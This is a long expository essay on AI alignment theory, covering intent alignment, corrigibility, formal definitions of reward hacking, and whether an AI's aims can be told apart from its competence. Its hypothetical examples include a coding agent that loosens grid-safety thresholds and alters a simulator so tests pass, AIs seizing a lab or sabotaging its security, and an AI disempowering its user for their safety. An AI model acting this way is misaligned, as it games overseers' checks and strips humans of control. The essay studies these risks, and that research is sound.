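Small errors also have different effects under the two ways of dividing the problem. If a powerful optimiser has a slightly wrong definition of what people want, the results may be very bad, as they were with the drug. Shah expected slightly imperfect motives to do less damage, because a system that is roughly trying to help may also help people find and correct its remaining faults. He acknowledged that this depended on what "slightly" means when applied to motives. The drawbacks he listed included that the idea was informal and that little work had been done on it.

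Dai accepted that the division might be useful but disagreed about which problems were urgent. Shah's scheme puts under competence both helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AIs. Dai considered these problems crucial and worried that using the narrow definition meant agreeing that they mattered less. Christiano conceded that it was bad to use a definition to set research priorities, and that he should not have written that the problems he excluded were much less urgent. But he still wanted a separate term because the problems seemed conceptually different.

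Dai also doubted that motivation and competence can be cleanly separated. Suppose developers build a perfect imitation of a person who wants to help, then make it more capable by letting it consult an oracle, a superintelligent system that answers questions. The imitation carelessly asks an unsafe question, and in answering it the oracle starts to optimise for something harmful. Shah first called this a failure of competence, since the imitation neither wanted nor foresaw the harm. Dai pointed out that the system as a whole had stopped trying to do what its user wanted, which sounds like a failure of motivation.

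When Dai pressed the point, Shah said the imitation was aligned but the combined system had no single motivation. Christiano thought the idea of trying could apply to a system of many agents as well as to one. He said the oracle is not aligned when someone asks it a question that causes harmful optimisation, and the combined system is not aligned in situations where the imitation would ask such a question. Dai then wondered whether alignment was a property of a system or of a system in a particular situation.

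That question matters for this view because Christiano wanted a property that holds for every input. If the combined system is aligned only when no one asks a dangerous question, it isn't aligned in the sense he gave in 2017. An amplified overseer has much the same structure as Dai's example, with a well-meaning agent consulting powerful helpers, so its motives may depend on whether its parts are competent enough to avoid dangerous requests.

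Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, questioned where a mistake ends and a bad aim begins. She considered an AI that infers people's goals from their behaviour, but makes false assumptions about how people behave and arrives at an entirely wrong set of goals. It might be trying to help and be wrong about what people want, or it might be optimising for something unrelated. Shah answered that the system as she described it was not aligned, but granted that the case was fuzzy. This case is harder than the apples because an error about what people want can become so large, and so resistant to correction, that "trying to help" no longer describes the AI well.

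### What the view requires of a policy

A policy aligned in this sense needs the right aim on all inputs, including ones its developers never imagined. The definition does not specify why the system has that aim. One critic observed that the definition covers both a system that shares its user's values and one that cooperates because it gets something in return, as an employee works for a wage. The second kind may stop helping once it is powerful enough to take what it wants. A system that cooperates purely for exchange may therefore not meet the definition, because its aim must also hold on inputs where it no longer needs the user.

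The policy also needs to be cautious about its own limits. In *Clarifying "AI alignment"*, Christiano wrote that an aligned system would try to find out what H wants in the way H wants it to. It would decide whether to ask if H prefers apples or oranges by weighing how much the choice matters to H, how confident it is, and how annoying the question would be. It could get this wrong, for instance by failing to realise that it was allowed to interrupt. A system could hardly be said to be doing its best if it saw that the drug was unlike anything people had ever approved, knew it could easily ask them, and went ahead without asking.

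Shah expected a well-motivated system to avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until people understood their values better. Dai asked how it could tell which actions those were. Someone who thinks only preventing suffering matters might regard almost any other use of resources as an irreversible loss, so a system that is very unsure about values can't avoid every action that some set of values condemns. Shah replied that he meant only that the system should avoid things that would seem crazy to a human, much as an employee has a sense of which decisions need the manager's approval. Another commenter reported unpublished experiments in which penalising an agent for changing its ability to achieve even random goals produced the desired caution. That suggests a system might recognise a drastic action without knowing the right values, though unpublished results are weak evidence.

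Finally, the policy needs some understanding of what helping is. Christiano noted that alignment is difficult to talk about at very low capability, because it may be meaningless to ask about the motives of an assistant that can't recognise or communicate with H. Shah gave the example of a program that recognises handwritten digits, which is useful without trying to help anyone. So although the 2018 definition no longer mentions capacity, it still applies only above some minimum capacity. ALBA begins with weak learners, and its argument requires them to be aligned from the start.

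### Whether a weak or restricted system can be corrigible

Dai raised this problem about security amplification, a later form of amplification that Christiano had introduced in October 2016. In it, the basic agents see only small pieces of a problem at a time. Dai had earlier pictured the first learner as something like a human upload that works for a day. He now realised that the basic agents would think in very alien ways, without a human's command of language, common sense or values.

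Christiano hoped that these agents would be corrigible, meaning they would keep their users informed, in control and able to correct them. His public account of corrigibility included helping users clarify their preferences and remain in effective control of their resources. Dai objected that this seemed to require a nearly human ability to understand the user and notice ambiguous instructions. Without that ability, Dai argued, a restricted agent would either refuse everything except tasks it could carry out literally and mechanically, or make mistakes like hacking a bank when someone asked it to make money.

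Christiano answered that he had meant helping to the best of the system's abilities, with no minimum level of helpfulness. He agreed that a small core of reasoning could not reliably detect ambiguities. He hoped instead to find a core that would not start working against the user's control as developers amplified it, and that would become more competent along the way, including at modelling the user and noticing ambiguities. Dai admitted that he had seriously misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility. Christiano called the misreading reasonable given his public writing, and said he still had no simple definition.

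A weak system can therefore be corrigible on Christiano's account, but for the weakest agents in the amplification series, "corrigible" means little more than "benign", because an agent that doesn't know what a user is can't keep the user informed. The more substantial claim is that amplification will add the missing understanding before it adds any dangerous optimisation. The definition alone gives no reason to expect that order.

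Dai argued that this could leave a dangerous gap even when the system reached human level overall. If it was still worse than a typical person at modelling its user, it would have to turn down many requests or make many more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano disagreed. He said that modelling the user well was only one of many things that affect how dangerous an assistant is, and he wasn't convinced the system would be bad at it by then. He expected this ability to depend mostly on the size of the trained model and how it used that capacity, rather than on how little the earliest agents had known.

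Another participant thought the problem was more fundamental. To know when to check with people, an assistant has to recognise which actions they would consider high-impact, and this may require concepts similar to theirs. A new chief executive can be capable and well-meaning and still wreck a company by misunderstanding what its founders cared about. The participant suspected that an AI starting with a very different kind of mind could learn people's concepts only after becoming much smarter than them, when they could no longer safely trust it.

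Christiano replied that corrigibility doesn't require the AI to generalise as a human would. He would not call an AI incorrigible for destroying a lot of value because it failed to see that a decision was morally important. He also expected subtle, well-intentioned catastrophes to be rare, and thought that human-like concepts would do little to prevent many of them, such as accidentally starting a nuclear war. The two sides disagreed mainly about how often a system that wants to help would cause a disaster without realising it, and neither had data on this.

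Christiano also thought an AI could be aligned without being corrigible. He imagined one that effectively pursued a person's long-term values but disempowered that person in the short term, so that it could expand faster and keep them safer. In general, though, he expected corrigible systems to be aligned.

### When users are easy to manipulate

One objection to Christiano was that people would notice the harm in r too late. Another was that humans are easy to manipulate. According to one reply, the core problem is therefore to establish what people really want in every circumstance, including exotic ones. Christiano was asking for an AI that tries to do what people want, which might be no easier than assuming that the first AI has the right goals.

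Christiano answered that he didn't know what his critic really wanted, even in mundane circumstances, but could easily describe a state of mind in which he tried his best to help the critic get it. He thought that state of mind would be enough to avert catastrophe. The same would be true if the critic were an alien whose mind had nothing in common with his own. An agent that is trying to help has a reason to find out more and to avoid tampering with the person it serves, even before it knows that person's values.

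The reply is strongest against deliberate manipulation. A system is not trying to do what people want if it persuades them to accept the drug while knowing they would reject it if they understood it. This requires "want" to mean more than what people ask for at the time, since a drugged population might well ask for more. Christiano said he meant an idealised sense of "want" that was hard to define, and that making it clear enough to guide an AI's behaviour was part of the alignment problem. Armstrong's doubt about whether human values extend to entirely new situations therefore applies to these idealised wants too.

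Good motives offer less protection against accidental manipulation. Dai worried that aligned AIs could give people so much power, or such unfamiliar choices, that people's moral judgement would fail to keep up. An AI sincerely trying to help might invent irresistible entertainments or produce philosophical arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive. Even asking for approval is risky, because the question might mislead or corrupt the person answering it. Shah suggested gradually expanding what AIs do, with people deliberating at length before approving anything that seemed particularly impactful. He also thought an AI could learn from history that power corrupts, but admitted he did not know how to deal with unprecedented dangers.

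Dai added that people could also use an aligned system to manipulate others. If Alice wants to manipulate Bob, her AI's alignment with her won't stop her from using it to do so. Shah thought such problems called mainly for changes in how people use AI. Christiano agreed that the corruption of human values was a real problem, but wanted to study it separately and under another name. He roughly estimated that working on it was ten times less cost-effective than working on alignment, though he said he would be happy to fund people to work on it.

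## The view that alignment always holds relative to a set of reachable options

Armstrong concluded that alignment makes no sense apart from capacity, and Christiano replied by defining it through what a system is trying to do. On a third view, which shares Armstrong's premise but not his conclusion, alignment is a relation between an objective and the options that a system can reach. Calling a reward "aligned" without naming the options is then incomplete, like calling someone "taller" without saying than whom, but the concept of alignment is still coherent.

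A system's reachable options are the policies it can find and carry out. Let Πc be this set at capacity c. If extra capacity only adds options, each set contains the ones before it. A reward is then aligned up to c if pursuing it is safe across Πc, and its alignment is unbounded if pursuing it is safe across every policy that any system could reach. Armstrong's reward r is safe on the small sets and unsafe on a larger one. The view has substance only if "safe across a set" is defined exactly, and research on reward hacking provides a definition.

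### When a proxy is safe on a set of policies

Reward hacking happens when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor results by the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as its first formal definition. They compare two reward functions over a set of policies Π in a fixed environment. Let J(π) be the total reward that policy π earns on average. The pair of rewards is hackable if Π contains two policies, π and π′, for which

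J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Switching from π to π′ would raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward. If Π contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable on Π, meaning that no switch within Π that raises the proxy reward can lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values the three rooms at 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives one point per room. The proxy ignores the differences between rooms but is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any single one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and the bedroom earns more points than cleaning only the kitchen (2 versus 1) but is worth less to the owner (2.5 versus 3).

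Giving the robot a battery that limits how many rooms it can clean turns this second case into an example about capacity.

| Rooms the battery allows | Is the proxy hackable? | Value if the robot maximises the proxy | Best possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 1 to 3, depending on the room | 3 |
| 2 | Yes | 2.5 to 4.5, depending on the rooms | 4.5 |
| 3 | Yes | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Adding policies to a set can't remove a bad pair that is already there, so a proxy that is hackable at one capacity stays hackable at every higher one, and a proxy that is unhackable at one capacity is unhackable at every lower one. This gives "safe up to c" a definite meaning. The drawback, shown in the last row, is that a proxy can fail the test even when maximising it gives the best possible result. With a full battery, the robot that maximises the proxy cleans the whole house, but the proxy still fails because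 of a policy change the robot might make during training. Skalse and colleagues accepted this because nobody can reliably predict which policies training will pass through or where it will stop.

Unhackability is also a weaker condition than Christiano's 2016 definition. If the robot has only enough charge to clean one room, it may clean the attic even when the kitchen is worth three times as much. A well-meaning robot that knew the owner's values would not. A reward that gives every policy the same score is also unhackable, although a learner can learn nothing from it. Skalse and colleagues describe unhackability as a notion of being "aligned enough". It guarantees only that getting better at the proxy does no harm.

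### Random choices and finite menus

A stochastic policy chooses its actions at random, with any probabilities. The main result is that, over the set of all such policies, the only unhackable proxies are those that give every policy the same score and those that rank policies exactly as the true reward does.

The cleaning robot example shows why randomness matters. With the attic, bedroom and kitchen worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of one point per room was unhackable as long as the robot made a definite choice. But suppose the robot cleans both the attic and the bedroom with probability 0.6 and otherwise does nothing. On average, it earns 1.2 points and produces 1.5 of value. That is a higher score than it would get for cleaning only the kitchen, which earns one point but produces 2 of value.

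The general argument uses the same trick. Mixing a policy that is best by both rewards with one that is worst by both, in different proportions, gives a scale that runs smoothly from worst to best. Any other policy matches some mixture in true reward and some mixture in proxy reward. If these mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them beats the policy by one reward and loses to it by the other, so the proxy is hackable. An unhackable proxy must therefore place every policy at the same point on the scale as the true reward does. This proof requires policies that can fix a mixture at the start and keep it throughout. Skalse and colleagues use a longer proof to reach the same result for policies that depend only on the current state.

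A capacity limit that keeps an agent from reaching every policy doesn't make an imperfect proxy unhackable if the agent can still fine-tune its action probabilities. The result covers any set of policies containing a small region in which the agent can slightly adjust all these probabilities in every direction. Such a region remains even if the set includes only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic.

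The opposite result holds for finite sets of policies. Given any true reward and any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently, there is always a proxy that is unhackable and informative without ranking the policies exactly as the true reward does. To prove this, Skalse and colleagues gradually change the true reward into one that reverses its ranking of some pair of policies. Before the first reversal, the changing reward must score two policies equally. Stopping there gives a proxy that ties policies the true reward distinguishes, but reverses none of its rankings. An agent choosing from a finite set, such as the deterministic policies in a finite environment, can therefore have an imperfect objective that it can improve on without ever lowering the true reward.

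However, the developers' proxy may not be one of the safe ones, and there may be little room for error. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. For each strict ranking that a reward could express, a simplified reward could ignore the difference between exactly one pair of policies without becoming useless. Every real system technically has finitely many policies, because computers store numbers with limited precision, but the more closely spaced the policies are, the closer an unhackable proxy must be to the true reward.

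The usefulness of a safety claim also depends on which policies are in the set. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which calls the definition "particularly strict", proves that a repaired proxy is unhackable relative to a set containing only the proxy's optimal policy and a reference policy. A developer can then replace the reference policy with a higher-scoring optimised one without lowering the true reward. But the proof doesn't cover the policies in between, and training may stop at one of them.

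Hackability is also a poor predictor of harm. A dishwashing reward is hackable because a robot could increase it by washing dishes instead of solving climate change, which is worth far more. But a robot is unlikely to discover how to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes and then abandon the solution. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. They suggest ignoring pairs of policies whose true values are nearly equal, or weighting pairs by how likely training is to encounter them. Weighting would suit a bounded agent well, since it never encounters most of what it could in principle do. Even so, they conclude that developers who optimise rewards must prevent hacking by restricting the available policies or controlling the optimisation.

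### How much a safe objective has to specify

A hackable proxy could lead to a worse outcome, but the harm may be as minor as a dirty kitchen. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) looked for conditions under which the result is a catastrophe. In their model, each policy leads to various outcomes with various probabilities. A true reward r\* gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1, but the agent has a fixed proxy r̂ instead. Both rewards are "consequentialist", meaning they score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. The agent knows its environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, so it represents the upper extreme of capability.

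Their definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The contemporary value, V0, is the best that anyone can expect from a policy that carries no information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot running an untrained neural network falls over, and the world stays as it was. The primordial value, V̄, is the best that anyone can expect from a capable agent optimising a reward that carries no such information. For example, a superintelligent robot maximising the output of a random network might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold, V†, between the two baselines. The lowest permitted threshold is V̄ + σ̄/2, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward that the capable agent obtains.

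A catastrophe in this sense requires a competent agent. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it does nothing, the utility keeps its existing grid, and an agent acting at random would struggle to get any of its code accepted. But if the agent's reward depends on the number of outages and on passing periodic simulation tests, a very capable agent may loosen the sensor thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the code still passes. This would create a serious risk of a large blackout. The definition is also broader than the ordinary meaning of "catastrophe", because if V† is set close to V0, it includes results only slightly worse than doing nothing.

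Theorem 1 gives a minimum for how much the proxy must reveal about the true reward if the agent is to stay at or above the threshold:

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1 / p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

The left-hand side is mutual information, the number of bits r̂ carries about r\*. Designers who send a message of fixed length, such as a set of human judgements, need at least this many bits. On the right-hand side, p is the highest attainability of any outcome. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might be in. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. Here it compares two biased coins, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

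A simple case shows where the product comes from. Every outcome is either safe or unsafe and has one of L labels, assigned at random. The environment selects one label, which the designers don't know in advance, and only outcomes with that label are attainable. The agent will bring about whichever attainable outcome the proxy ranks highest. The proxy's ranking therefore works as a separate list for each label, and a large enough share of these lists must have a safe outcome at the top. Each list takes about D bits to specify. There are L lists, and each outcome is attainable with probability 1/L, so the total is about D divided by that probability. Marklund and colleagues compare the lists to a contingency plan.

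Whether the bound is prohibitive depends on D and p. If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is also one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is a tiny data set by current standards. Marklund and colleagues get much larger figures by assuming that specifying one outcome takes terabytes and that the plan must list millions or billions of outcomes. But D reflects the information needed to pick out *some* safe outcome, which is terabytes only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. They might be that rare for a coding agent, because an outcome is a long stream of prompts, data and logs, and nearly every possible stream is gibberish.

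However, a person can rule out gibberish in one sentence. Theorem 1 excludes such shortcuts because it assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about whether another is. Human values have far more structure. An instruction to keep the lights on covers a vast number of outcomes at once, so specifying a safe objective may be much easier than the theorem implies.

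Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and partly address it in Theorem 2. They sort outcomes into groups, with identical rewards within a group and independent rewards between groups, and p becomes the attainability of the most attainable group. They argue that grouping won't help much in a deterministic environment, because they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If attainability varies within a group, grouping can help a great deal. Suppose a group has 1,000 outcomes, each independently attainable with probability 1/1,000. The chance that at least one is attainable is about 63 per cent, so if no group is more attainable than this, the factor 1/p falls from 1,000 to about 1.6. The theorems don't establish which assumption is closer to the truth.

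Two further assumptions limit what the result means for ALBA. The first is that the true reward is independent of what is attainable, so good outcomes are neither easier nor harder to bring about than bad ones. The second is that the objective stays fixed, whereas ALBA replaces the overseer, and with it the reward, in every round. ALBA's learners also receive approval for individual actions. Marklund and colleagues would class this as "deontological" rather than consequentialist, although the overseer may still judge those actions by their consequences.

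### A suitable limit exists, but where?

The part of the paper closest to Christiano's index is Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. Here the agent balances the proxy against staying close to a default. It chooses a probability distribution P over policies to maximise

λ × (expected proxy reward under P) − D(P ‖ P0),

where P0 is an even choice among the best uninformed policies. The number λ is the optimisation pressure. With λ close to zero the agent barely moves from the default, and as λ grows it approaches the unrestricted maximiser of Theorem 1.

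According to the theorem, however few bits the designers can convey, there is some proxy within that budget and some positive λ for which the agent does better than V0. The theorem assumes that the sets of policies and outcomes are finite and that some of the default policies sometimes turn out better than others.

In an invented example of this effect, the default is to pick one of 1,000 policies at random, each with equal probability. Five hundred achieve nothing, and their proxy reward and true value are both 0. Another 499 are useful, and both figures are 1. The last policy exploits a loophole and has a proxy reward of 5 but a true value of −10.

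| Optimisation pressure λ | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1.05 | −0.06 |
| 2 | 4.34 | −8.26 |

Light pressure moves the agent from useless policies to useful ones, but more pressure concentrates it on the loophole, and the true value collapses while the proxy keeps rising. The contentment maximiser in the five-option example was similarly helpful while its limit was level 3.

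Theorem 3 proves that a suitable limit exists but doesn't show how to find it. In the example, the best pressure is about 0.4, but calculating this requires knowing how common the loophole is and how much harm it does. A designer who knew that could close the loophole instead. If the loophole did 100 units of harm instead of 10, the average true value would fall from the start, and no amount of pressure with this proxy would beat the default. The theorem would still hold, because it guarantees only that *some* proxy works. The proof constructs one by adding random noise to a scaled-down copy of the true reward. The theorem also sets no minimum on the gain, which could be too small to matter.

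According to the proof, a first small increase in pressure helps when the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated across the default policies. Developers might estimate this correlation by sampling and judging ordinary behaviour, but they could not use it to work out where the decline begins.

Marklund and colleagues mention two existing ways to hold a system back: training a language model to stay close to its pretrained version, and stopping training early. Both also limit how useful the system can become.

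### How far up the scale a solution must hold

If every practical objective has a limit, developers have to decide how high that limit needs to be. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI set a demanding standard in *Robustness to Scale*. A proposal is robust to scaling up if its safety doesn't depend on the system being weak, and he suggested checking this by imagining that the system actually maximised whatever it optimises for. Proposals that don't seem strongly robust worry him a great deal, partly because he expects large jumps in capability to come quickly. But he accepted that developers might have to rely on systems that aren't very robust and be careful not to push them too far. He wanted them at least to realise they were doing so.

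Garrabrant also described robustness to scaling down, which complicates the picture of nested sets. Unhackability carries over from a larger set of options to a smaller one, but a weaker system usually also predicts and chooses less well. His example is a system that predicts what people would approve of and, if its predictions are perfect, takes only actions that the predicted people would accept. If its predictions are poor, the errors may multiply as it stacks many predicted humans together, and it can end up optimising for something that looks random. Amplification also stacks many copies of a weak learner, so an argument that works at high capacity could fail for the weakest systems in the series. Conjecture's *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022) argues that this kind of robustness is more important than its author had once thought. A commenter on Garrabrant's post was less concerned,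 provided developers could verify that the relevant component was well above the level at which the system would fail.

The third kind, robustness to relative scale, concerns systems whose parts must stay evenly matched. If one part suggests plans and another checks them for flaws, a suggester that improves faster may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. ALBA's learners and overseers must also stay matched. One commenter hoped it would be enough to assume that a single training update doesn't make a model much better. Another replied that this might not be enough when the two sides have different jobs, because practice may improve one side faster.

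The philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes a lower standard, rejecting "safety at all scales" as the meaning of solving alignment. He distinguishes a minimal superintelligence, which is vastly better than human experts at almost every cognitive task, from the most powerful agents anyone could ever build. He thinks people should aim to use the minimal kind safely and then ask for its help in going further, so the same techniques need not work at every capability level. If such a system tried its hardest and reported that it could find no safe way to continue, humans working alone would not have found one either.

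Carlsmith's earlier notes, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, make this explicit by listing the parts of a safety goal. One part is how confident developers want to be that their techniques would also work on more capable models. Carlsmith wrote that his own goal doesn't strictly require such scaling, but it does require the first superintelligences to choose, given the options they actually have, to help make their successors safe. This resembles the handover in Christiano's series, and it is still needed under a lower ceiling.

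Garrabrant and Carlsmith disagree more about how much control developers will have over the pace of capability growth than about the concept. Alignment that holds only up to the minimal level is enough if developers can stop there and consult the system. If capability jumps past that level before anyone notices, they need an objective that was already safe at higher levels. One commenter on Garrabrant's post, drawing on the study of complex systems, doubted that even apparently scale-invariant properties hold across more than a certain number of orders of magnitude. If that is right, every claim of alignment holds only up to some level of capability, which may be unknown.

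### Whether capacity fits on one scale

As Christiano recognised, a single number can't always rank systems with different strengths. In his notes, Carlsmith refers to a "capability profile" and expects that even systems short of full superintelligence will be strongly superhuman in some important domains. Two such systems may each have options that the other lacks.

Defining alignment relative to a set of options, Π, works better here than the phrase "aligned at capacity c", because developers can claim that a proxy is safe on Π without giving Π a number. But safety on one set carries over only to its subsets, so developers can't infer that a system is safe because it has a lower average score on a battery of tests. It may still have an option that the safer-looking system lacked.

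The limits also measure different things. ALBA's c restricts the resources that go into a learner. The λ of Marklund and colleagues restricts how far an agent departs from its default, even though the agent knows its environment perfectly. The term "limited capacity" hides this difference because it could describe both a large model trained to stay close to its pretrained version, which might recognise the loophole and rarely use it, and a small model with no such restraint, which might use every loophole it can find.

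Options depend on a system's surroundings as well as its abilities. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues define hackability relative to an environment as well as a set of policies. Carlsmith observes that AIs could sabotage a laboratory's cybersecurity more easily if they were doing most of the security work. Giving a model a password adds options to Πc, even if the model, its reward and c stay the same. Any claim that a system is aligned on its reachable options therefore has to specify what access the system has.

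Knowing what is in the set is even harder. To show that a proxy is unhackable on Πc, developers need to account for strategies that nobody has thought of. Tests reveal only some of the things a system can do, so they give a lower bound on the set. This is not a problem for the cleaning robot, because its eight combinations of rooms are easy to list.

### Bad aims without opportunity

Two systems might both do excellent work even though one would seize control of its laboratory if it could and the other would not do so under any circumstances. Suppose the first has no means of seizing control, and the two systems' policies are equally good for people across all the options they can reach. The view then counts both systems as aligned, whereas Christiano's definition distinguishes between them.

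This may be acceptable for some practical decisions. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* counts the problem as solved even if people only control their superintelligences and get the work they want, without the systems sharing their values. Carlsmith chose this definition deliberately and calls it somewhat deviant. But he also distinguishes a system's options from its motives. He describes "vulnerability-to-alignment" conditions, in which AIs could take over and human safety comes to depend on whether they choose to try. *Giving AIs safe motivations* deals with contexts where rogue behaviour could succeed, which he calls "dangerous inputs". A system's past good behaviour offers no protection in those contexts if it behaved well only because it lacked the means to go rogue.

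A defender of the relational view can reply that the options are whole policies rather than single actions. Behaving well for a year and then exploiting an unguarded server is one policy, and it belongs in the set of reachable options if the system can carry it out. The power-seeking system that passes over a week may therefore fail over two years, so "no opportunity" has to mean no opportunity for as long as the system runs. This makes the view stricter than it first appears, but few developers could promise that an opportunity will never arise.

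Proponents of this view could extend the claim to every situation the system might ever face. It would then come close to Christiano's requirement that a system try to do what its users want "for every input", but it would no longer be limited enough to check. If the claim covers only reachable options, it can't distinguish two systems that behave identically on all of those options but for different reasons. Developers most need that distinction when they are about to expand what a system can reach, because only one of the two can be relied on to behave well afterwards.

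## Can a system's aims be told apart from its competence?

Christiano's reply to Armstrong splits a system's behaviour into an aim and an ability. Intent alignment depends only on the aim, so a helper that drugs everyone by mistake is aligned, while a contentment maximiser that makes the same choices is misaligned.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that choices alone can't separate a system's aims from its competence, even for an observer who knows what the system would do in every possible situation. They were writing about inverse reinforcement learning applied to people, which infers what someone wants from what they do, often so that a machine can help them get it. Most of its methods assume that people choose the best action for their goals, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic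 mistakes, so the machine has to infer both what they want and how well they pursue it.

### Planners and rewards

In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, a reward function R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner p is a rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy π. All of an agent's skill, bias and confusion belongs to the planner. The agent as a whole is a pair (p, R), and the pair fits an observed policy if

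p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward and always returns that policy. A devoted helper's behaviour is therefore also consistent with a wish to harm the user, combined with a planner so bad at causing harm that it helps instead.

Further observation doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows the agent's complete policy. Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this with two milder problems. In the first, an observer can't tell whether every reward has been doubled, but this is harmless because doubling doesn't change the agent's preferences. In the second, the ambiguity disappears once the observer has watched a perfectly rational agent in enough environments. When the agent's rationality is unknown, the ambiguity remains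 and can lead to large losses of reward. They apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that whatever policy a machine adopts without knowing how rational the agent is, its shortfall in reward under some possible reward function is at least half the largest shortfall any policy could have.

### One booking, four explanations

Suppose a travel assistant chooses the cheaper of two tickets. At least four pairs fit the choice.

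| Reward for cheap ticket | Reward for dear ticket | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks the higher reward |
| −1 | 0 | Picks the lower reward |
| 0 | 0 | Books the cheap ticket whatever the rewards |
| 0 | 1 | Picks the higher reward, but mixes up the tickets |

The assistant in the top row wants to save the traveller money and is good at it. The second has the opposite goal but reliably chooses the worst action for achieving it. The third has no goal, only a habit. The last wants the airline's commission, which comes with the expensive ticket, but is too confused to get it.

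For any policy, however complicated, an observer can write a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. An agent that maximises this reward will follow the policy exactly, and so will an agent that minimises its negative, or one that has no reward and just follows the policy. Because all three behave identically, observing more of a system's behaviour would not show which of them it is.

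Christiano's definition runs into this difficulty twice, because "trying" requires separating the AI's aim from its skill, and "what people want" requires doing the same for people. If people ask for the drug once they have taken it, their requests are consistent with either a new preference that they are satisfying competently or an old preference that the drug has overridden. Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that both explanations predict the same behaviour, but only the second describes the people as manipulated.

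### Why the simplest explanation isn't the right one

Scientists also face many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this preference works for pairs of planners and rewards, measuring a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that writes it out.

Any pair of planner and reward that fits the policy π contains enough information to produce π, so it can't be much simpler than π. The three artificial pairs each need little more than a copy of π and a few extra lines of code, so they are about as simple as any pair that fits π can be.

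The explanation of behaviour that people would recognise as correct probably needs information beyond the behaviour itself. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable account of these buyers has to state how much of each price reflects what they wanted and how much reflects the irrelevant number, and explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Cultures and individuals disagree about what counts as rational, so any particular judgement of what is rational adds information that the behaviour doesn't contain. This part of the argument is a conjecture with supporting evidence.

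The result about opposite goals doesn't depend on the conjecture. For any planner and reward that fit an agent's behavior, we can reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back before acting. The policy stays the same and the program is only slightly longer, so we can't use simplicity to tell even whether an agent wants something or wants to avoid it. All of this assumes a programming language in which such operations are short. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest, but they would need to know the correct explanation first.

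People nevertheless judge one another's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

### Adding assumptions about rationality

An observer can make such an assumption about an AI system. If we assume that the travel assistant usually picks the option with the higher reward and can tell the tickets apart, only the top row of the table remains possible, and "the assistant wants to save money" has a definite meaning. But that meaning depends on an assumption that no amount of behaviour could confirm.

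A common assumption is that an agent chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's value. This allows for random mistakes, but systematic mistakes lead to wrong inferences about the agent's aims. For example, someone who intends to save for retirement but puts it off every month will seem not to want to save.

ALBA's capacity limit gives developers some independent knowledge of the planner, since a small model with little computing power can't be carrying out a very elaborate plan. But the limit only bounds the system's skill and doesn't show how the system uses it. It also helps little with Vanessa Kosoy's example of an AI that infers entirely the wrong goals from people's behaviour. Under the definition, that AI counts as trying to help and failing badly if the assumptions about rationality allow very large errors, but as pursuing something else if they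 allow only small ones, so the classification depends on which assumptions someone chose.

### Looking inside the system

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which different computations produce the same action. Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She has a full house, and Bob can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely, although he has been playing very confidently. She may want the money and call because she trusts the odds. Or she may have the opposite goal in this hand, to flatter Bob by losing to him, and call because his confidence makes her think he will win.

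They then write a short program for each version of Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* a half. Both programs return "call", but anyone who reads the code can see which one is trying to win the money.

That reading relies on the variable names. A variable called "chance of winning" might stand for something else, and the variables inside a neural network have no names. Researchers would have to work out what the network's internal activity represents, which would again require some of the judgement they hoped to avoid.

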